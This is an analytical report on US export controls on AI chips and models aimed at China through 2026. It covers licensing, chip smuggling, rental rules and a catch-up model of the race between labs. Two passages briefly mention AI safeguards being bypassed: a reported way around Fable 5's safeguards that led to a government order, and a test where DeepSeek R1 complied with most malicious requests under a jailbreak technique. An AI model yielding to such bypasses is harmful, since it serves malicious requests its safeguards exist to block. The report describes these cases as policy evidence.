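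Controls on chipmaking machines take the longest to have an effect because a factory can keep using the machines it has. They also affect how long the other controls will matter, since China would not need to import or rent advanced chips if it made enough of its own. Suppliers of rented chips and American models, by contrast, can cut off access at any time.

### From the first chip rule to a worldwide one

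In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, along with computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limit. The rule's replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped that test in favour of performance density, which measures a chip's processing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply a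 company headquartered in China even if its data centre was elsewhere.

The next round came in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) describes new controls on high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software, some of which apply to products made outside the United States. BIS also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

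In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using at least 10^26 computing operations. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed can do that many operations in three months.

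In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take in the meantime.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make in large numbers. He wanted BIS to set its limit just above China's own best chips and raise the limit as those chips improved, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

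Trump instead allowed a faster chip. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, which Tom's Hardware puts at 3.3 to 6.7 times the speed of the H20. In January 2026 BIS put the decision into a rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now considers each application separately. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

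- China may receive no more than half the volume of the product that American customers receive.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.
- The exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places.

A day after BIS released the rule, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of advanced chips that are not for American use, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports. Chips bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, so the government collects its share through the tariff.

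Trump argued that H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. That works only if Chinese companies buy H200s in place of Huawei chips. Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so in the short term most H200s would probably add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei chips.

### How many H200s reached China?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China. BIS approved 879,000, or 26 percent, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent. It also reports that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as firms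 it alleges have Chinese military backing.

If all the chips had arrived, they would have increased China's compute, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by almost a third. About ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping. It had aimed to start before mid-February and expected its first orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Neither Nvidia nor the committee has said how many chips were delivered.

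Only part of the shortfall in H200 shipments to China can be credited to US export controls. Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* says that US conditions made shipments difficult, but also that Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

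Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government acted after a trusted partner, which Gold identifies as Amazon, reported a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

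Within two weeks the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, so China was not the obvious target. Still, the order showed that Washington can use export law to cut off a model within hours. But American customers lost access too, and a longer ban would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using their own company's best models.

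The government has not turned the June order into a permanent rule. In November, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent just over a third of their compute abroad. The Institute for Progress expects a smaller share, a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

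For years US export rules barely covered renting chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The requirement had been in force since 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5* (2026) points out, but the failed AI Diffusion Rule had left some companies unsure whether it still applied. The guidance covered the supply of chips but not their rental, so a Singaporean company could still buy them without a licence for its own data centre and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen.

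Pressure to change this came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have investigated since 2024 for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

Days after Huang's resignation, BIS released a rule on rented computing, which took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains the rule's two main parts. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. They also need one for any data centre anywhere that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes.

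Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese companies rent more than a thousand times that amount, so the limit is low enough to cover any single data centre that matters to a frontier lab. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS will judge applications case by case. The effect on Chinese compute could therefore range from small to severe, and little of it would show before the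 end of 2026.

BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. In its reading, the 2023 rule always required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wants companies that read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

### How many restricted chips get through?

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 450,000 H100s make up about 16 percent of China's compute. The smuggling figure is probably one of the least certain parts of the estimate, because smugglers try to avoid the customs records that legal imports leave.

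On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence" of diversion.

Public records confirm that restricted chips are in use in China, but the records involve small numbers of chips. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. In one case, a university on the Entity List bought two H200s, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*.

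The Megaspeed case could involve far more chips. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 115,000 chips. Investigators haven't said how many of them, if any, ended up in China.

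Criminal cases have been slow and have covered only a small part of the estimated trade. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Singapore has charged five people in a case about servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. One of them, the head of a cloud company, was arrested in February 2025, pleaded not guilty and was still awaiting trial in November 2026. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or roughly 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate.

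BIS has few resources for this work. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Megaspeed alone spent 24 times that amount on Nvidia hardware. BIS also has to cover every other kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Some delays have causes other than a lack of money. BIS asked Nvidia for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. BIS didn't add Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said four agencies favoured listing the company but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, did not.

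Even then, people disagreed about what the listing covered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it left out the usual footnote on foreign-made goods that contain American technology. This could matter because Nvidia has its chips made mainly in Taiwan. BIS told Gulf News (*Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*) that supplying Megaspeed with any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

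### What Congress may change

On 3 December, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills had not become law when Eastland reported the agreement for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

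- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sold abroad.
- The Match Act would push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines.

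The first would leave fewer decisions to BIS and the president, which is part of its purpose. It would change little immediately, because the Trump administration already refuses to sell Blackwells to China.

The MATCH Act might have the largest long-term effect. American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Advanced machines need regular maintenance, so ending it could reduce Chinese production much sooner than a ban on new sales would. An earlier version of the bill would have banned these companies from servicing machines at certain Chinese factories. According to Eastland, lawmakers softened the ban to a requirement for American permission.

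Opponents say the bills would help China. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He expects chip buyers to turn to Huawei in the same way.

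The comparison is weaker for AI chips now, because buyers outside China can't switch to Huawei in large numbers while it struggles to supply China itself. It could become stronger in the 2030s if Chinese production grows. The case for selling to China is weaker still, since the Chinese government is already trying to replace American chips whether or not the US allows their sale.

### How China has responded

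Beijing's own limits on buying American chips leave Chinese labs with less compute now but give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers and money to design better chips.

That support may be working. In September Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to Prothom Alo. If DeepSeek can do so without a long delay, other Chinese labs will have less reason to seek Nvidia chips.

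China has also responded by using its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines, since it refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements that would have covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with closer checks on anything for advanced chips. Like American controls on chipmaking machines, these would have worked slowly, by delaying new equipment while existing data centres kept running.

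The new requirements gave Beijing something to offer in negotiations. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended them for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

BIS then added no one to the Entity List for 13 months, until it listed Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Washington also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The truce was probably one reason, and the administration's wish to sell more American chips may have been another. When BIS restricted rented computing in November 2026, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" and said the rule departed from what the two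 countries had agreed.

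## Have export controls slowed frontier development?

Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured by how much. American labs set the pace of the frontier, and there is little sign that the controls have changed that pace. A policy can hold China back without making any American lab faster or slower, so evidence about one effect is little help in judging the other.

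### Where the controls enter the equations

In Gan's country model, a shortage of chips slows the follower's own research, and limits on access to American models reduce δ, the rate of diffusion. Neither term appears in the leader's equation.

Gan derives how much a small cut to each would lengthen catch-up time:

months gained by cutting own research ≈ percentage cut × lag

months gained by cutting diffusion ≈ percentage cut × (catch-up time − lag)

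With a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. The follower's own research supplies only a fifth of its progress at the start, but diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, so the last part of catching up depends on its own research. If the lag were eight months, cutting the follower's research would add twice as much time as an equal cut in diffusion, and if it were four months, the reverse would be true.

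Gan also simulated some larger changes.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 13.3 months |
| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

The second row is the closest to a ban on new chips, because the follower keeps the chips it has and falls behind gradually. The table doesn't show that stopping copying is a better policy than restricting chips, because it compares cuts of different sizes and Gan leaves out what each would cost and whether a government could achieve it.

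### What does a 60 percent price rise do to research?

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls made compute 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. At that price, a fixed budget buys 62.5 percent as much compute. If research speed scales with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), this would slow Chinese labs' research by about a fifth, to 79 percent of its speed without the controls.

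In Gan's model, a loss of that size would add a little over a month to the catch-up time. Its effect on the lag depends on how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. Under the earlier formula for the long-run lag, the price rise alone would eventually put Chinese labs four months further behind if they learned nothing. But in the constant-speed example, where diffusion supplies 80 percent of China's progress, removing the price rise would shorten the lag only from 6 months to 5.6.

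Research could slow by much more than a fifth if a lab keeps serving the same customers. Suppose that without controls a lab would have had 100 units of compute and used 45 for customers, 5 for safety and 50 for capability research, as in Gan's baseline. The price rise leaves it with 62.5 units. If it does so and also keeps up the same safety work, only 12.5 units remain for capability research, which then runs at half speed.

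Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a similar problem at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said American companies devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*.

Chinese companies also have fewer chips because they spend only about a quarter as much on them as American companies, the AI Futures Project estimates. If export controls hadn't raised the prices they pay, they would have added about a quarter as much compute as American companies, instead of about a sixth. So most of the gap in new compute would remain without export controls, unless Chinese companies spent more once they could buy freely.

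Without export controls, some Chinese developers would probably have bought more advanced chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed bans on advanced chips instead. But DeepSeek's parent is a hedge fund, and other Chinese developers may find it harder to raise money.

### What would China have built with free access to chips?

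A short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. Their effect is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had if its companies could buy any chip they wanted. A six-month lag could mean that the controls tripled what would have been a two-month lag, or that they made no difference because China would have been six months behind anyway. Tests of today's models can't show which is true, because they measure only the actual lag.

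Comparing how far Chinese models lagged American ones before and after the controls doesn't help much. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip rule of October 2022. The controls also took effect gradually, as Chinese companies kept buying slightly weaker Nvidia chips, using their stockpiles and renting chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The models that testers compared in 2026 therefore came from companies that still had a good deal of American computing power.

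The success of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 doesn't prove that the controls are counterproductive, although *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that it does. The article points out that Washington put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025 and that the model runs on only eight H20s. But training the model would have taken many more chips than running it does. The H20 is also an American chip, so the example doesn't show that Z.ai could manage without American hardware.

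A lag does not by itself prove that the export controls worked, because a country that spends a quarter as much on chips would probably trail for that reason alone.

### Signs of a slowdown

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its own model, provides some of the best evidence. It says the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek had little reason to invent this weakness, but the report doesn't say whether export controls caused the compute shortage.

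At the January conference, Tencent's Yao Shunyu called chip-manufacturing capacity the main bottleneck, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less, but Yao thought China could realistically catch up in that time, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

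These executives had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that Beijing was deciding whether to let companies buy Nvidia's H200, and that one analyst suggested the executives were lobbying for permission. Tang's warning didn't come true in the next six months, at least on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind at its release that January, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July.

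The shortage affected customers earlier. In July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* concludes that the restrictions had hurt Chinese companies most in running their models. This fits the progress law, in which a chip shortage reduces the number of model copies a lab can run by more than it slows research.

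Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that month, the new rule on rented computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad. One person estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until about mid-2027.

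Longer gaps between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it was released. If the frontier keeps moving and Moonshot releases a model with that same lag every six months, its newest model would be 7.4 months behind on average. With a release every 12 months, the average would be 10.4 months. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures, and another Chinese lab could overtake Moonshot in the meantime.

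Reuters' anonymous sources didn't blame chips alone for the delay to GLM-5.5. One said the model was late partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The rental rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay to a model due that month, although Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. Safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot, which had started copying from Google's and Meta's models instead. If labs can copy from other companies' models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, those two companies' defences may reduce δ less than their own records suggest.

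Defences against copying and limits on rented computing probably affect different stages of training. Answers distilled from other models are most useful in post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan therefore expects the defences to delay updates to existing models first, and the computing limits to delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. He expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

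The rental rule could provide better evidence than anything so far, because Chinese labs differ in how much they rely on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend on them more than other developers do. If rented chips matter, those two should fall further behind DeepSeek during 2027. If every Chinese lab slows down by the same amount, the crackdown on distillation would be a more likely cause.

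ChinaTalk's estimates imply that losing all rented chips would cut China's compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million. Chinese research would then run about 20 percent slower, nearly the same loss as from the 60 percent price rise. Labs that rent most of their chips would lose much more, unless the American government licenses their suppliers.

### How Chinese labs adapted

DeepSeek trained V3, the model that preceded R1, on Nvidia's H800. This version of the H100 had slower connections and complied with the 2022 rule. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse.

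DeepSeek's success shows that the first rule left Chinese labs with chips good enough to train a model close to the leading ones. It is weaker evidence about the later rules, because the US banned sales of the H800 chip to China in 2023. The AI Futures Project attributes the success partly to the large number of chips DeepSeek bought before the controls tightened.

DeepSeek has since trained larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took just under 10^25 operations. About 3,100 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do this in three months. A national shortage of chips therefore needn't stop a Chinese lab from training a good model. It is more likely to limit how many experiments the lab can run beforehand,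 how much reinforcement learning it can do afterwards and how many customers it can serve.

Chinese developers also turned to open-weight models. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user, because people can run the model on their own hardware or through an American hosting service. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between this shift and American policy. They counted how often developers "forked" (copied to modify) language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones.

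The difference is large in relative terms, but it amounts to one extra fork per Chinese project about every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues report an association and don't claim that the controls caused the increase. Both countries encouraged open-source AI before the chip rules, and ChatGPT appeared a month after the first one, so interest in language models would have grown anyway. Forks also measure how many people are working with AI, not progress at the frontier.

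Moving to Chinese chips has been harder. In 2025, DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips after officials encouraged it to use them, and had to delay the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Mint reports that the company switched to Nvidia chips for some of the training. The delay was an indirect effect of the controls, although Beijing's pressure to use Huawei chips also contributed.

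By late 2026 more Chinese labs were trying to train models on domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself, The Straits Times reported in *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. If so, the controls would slow China most in the next few years.

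### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Some critics think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese researchers to do more with fewer chips. Lin raised the possibility at the January conference, asking whether innovation happens "in the hands of the rich, or the poor", according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026).

Chip scarcity probably influenced what Chinese researchers studied. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022 China's research shifted, relative to other topics, towards compressing models, fine-tuning only some of their parameters and running them more efficiently. DeepSeek also limited how many machines could work on each token in V3, which reduced the traffic between chips and suited the H800's slow connections. But a method like this mostly recovers performance lost to the controls, so it doesn't necessarily give DeepSeek an advantage over a lab with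 unrestricted chips.

Efficiency was also improving quickly in the United States. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Jin and colleagues cite. The cheaper model in that comparison was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B from Google, a company with more compute than any Chinese lab. A company with many chips also has good reason to save compute, because halving the cost of each answer saves the most money for the company that sells the most answers.

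Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 he identified for V3, and he thinks even that figure is an overestimate because developers tend to cite their own work. American researchers developed several of the most important methods before the first chip controls, including the transformer, FlashAttention (which speeds up a central calculation in language models) and ZeRO (which spreads training across many chips).

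A scarcity of chips can't have caused most of the efficiency gains in DeepSeek's V3. It may have pushed DeepSeek to combine existing methods sooner or more skilfully than its rivals, but the AI Futures Project believes Western models released around the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price. To isolate the effect of scarcity, someone would have to compare similar labs with different numbers of chips, and nobody has published such a study.

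Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed half of the 36 innovations in his study with no more than eight H100s, and concludes that controls on AI hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. If he is right, the research elasticity for this kind of work could be well below 0.5, and a chip shortage would slow China less than Gan's equation implies.

Anthropic argues the opposite, that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Barnett's method can't rule this out, because he counted only the compute reported in the papers that introduced each innovation. Those papers omit failed experiments and many of the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a frontier model. He also left out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all post-training work.

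In Barnett's data, the computing power reported for new innovations more than doubled each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies would still have enough chips for that, but they could test fewer ideas at once than their American rivals.

### Has the American frontier changed pace?

In Gan's equations, controls on China have no effect on the leader's pace. In reality, they could slow American labs by reducing American chip companies' income, or speed them up by leaving more chips for American buyers. They could also change how much urgency American labs feel.

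*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Nvidia expected restrictions on the H20 to reduce its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter of 2025. The company had forecast sales of $45 billion for that quarter, so the loss was about 15 percent of what it would otherwise have sold. The paper also cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, although the lost sales could in principle have left Nvidia with less money to develop new chips. Nvidia had little trouble finding other customers for its best chips, but it couldn't easily sell its H20 stock elsewhere because it had designed the chip for China.

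American labs may have gained a little computing power. Washington approved 879,000 H200s and similar chips for China, but few seem to have arrived. If American developers had received as much extra computing power as those chips provide, the US total would have grown by about 6 percent and their research would have run about 3 percent faster. These estimates are probably too high, because chips made for other buyers wouldn't all have gone to American AI labs.

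Something similar could happen with rented chips. The November rule has left data centres in Southeast Asia with spare capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. American companies could rent it, though building software and moving data to new sites would take time.

Controls on American models can affect the leader directly, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice. Chip controls have had no comparable effect on American labs.

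No one has published an estimate of how much the controls have changed the overall pace of American AI development. The measurable effects on chip supply and income seem small, so the largest effect may come from how American companies and officials respond to China.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argued for tighter controls in May 2026 by describing two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes for smuggled and rented chips, restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democratic governments have time to set rules for AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.

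In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic warns in its summary that China could overtake the United States, but the scenario leaves China slightly behind. In terms of model capability alone, the scenario is much like 2026.

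Anthropic expects a close race to make AI less safe because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese labs are as careful as American ones, and says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

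Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, because Chinese labs compete with it for customers and, when they rent Nvidia chips abroad, for computing power. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell a competing model, holds a similar view. It says nothing matters more than chip controls for people who want America to win the race, but it would prefer the two countries to stop racing and agree on how to develop AI responsibly.

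The lead Anthropic hopes for would require large changes. In the constant-speed example, even ending all of China's own research would increase its lag only from 6 months to about 7.5. The United States would have to halve the rate of copying to increase the lag to 12 months, and cut the rate by three-quarters to increase the lag to 24.

If Chinese labs didn't copy at all, the US advantage in chips could produce its whole lead. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. By the long-run formula, that ratio implies a 21-month lag, near the top of Anthropic's range. This compares whole countries, though, and the lag between leading labs would be shorter if China pooled its chips while American labs remained separate.

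Critics also doubt that a lead would last. Abiri, whose article came out before Anthropic's, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for such a short-lived advantage. But a percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months barely changes, and Chinese models have stayed at least several months behind on Epoch's index since 2023. American labs have kept their lead by making new advances as China copied old ones. This is a reason to expect some lead to continue, but not a two-year lead.

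Another objection is that the controls will help Chinese chipmakers in the long run by giving them customers. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. This reply is strong for a scenario set in 2028, but weaker if the most important years come in the 2030s, when the AI Futures Project expects China to make chips in large numbers.

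Commey points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained. A longer American lead would therefore delay the spread of new dangerous capabilities without removing the ones that anyone can already download.

Even a two-year lead might not make American labs more careful. It would weaken the argument that they can't slow down because of China, but they would still compete with each other. In Gan's model of three labs, which has no foreign rival, competition for customers and profit is enough to produce an 18-month race. Abiri argues that talk of a race with China also gives companies and politicians a reason to oppose safety rules, and a campaign for tighter controls can add to that talk. Anthropic says a lead would give democracies "critical breathing room", but none of the three policies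 it recommends would limit how fast American labs develop AI.

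## Can the leading country slow down without being overtaken?

A standard objection to slowing American AI development is that China would keep going and take the lead. President Trump made a version of this objection at his September summit with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

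People who want frontier AI development to slow down also take seriously the objection that the leading country could be overtaken. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises it in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires international verification.

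In Gan's calibrated country model, the leader could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up, or continue for years at a small fraction of full speed without losing its lead.

### How slow is too slow?

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research, a, and by copying a fraction δ of the capability gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, then

monthly change in the gap = v − a − δ × gap

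The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

settled gap = (v − a) / δ

The follower never draws level if the leader's speed, v, is greater than the speed of the follower's own research, a, because the gap between them settles at a positive value. If v is less than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

A leader can stay above this threshold and still have very little time to react if something goes wrong. Once the gap has settled, the catch-up time is

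ln(v ÷ a) / δ

The table applies these formulas to the constant-speed example, in which the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's full speed and δ is 13 percent.

| Leader's speed | Catch-up time once the gap settles | When the follower passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | Never |
| Half | 6.8 months | Never |
| A quarter | 1.6 months | Never |
| A tenth | None | After 16 months |
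| Halted | None | After 12 months |

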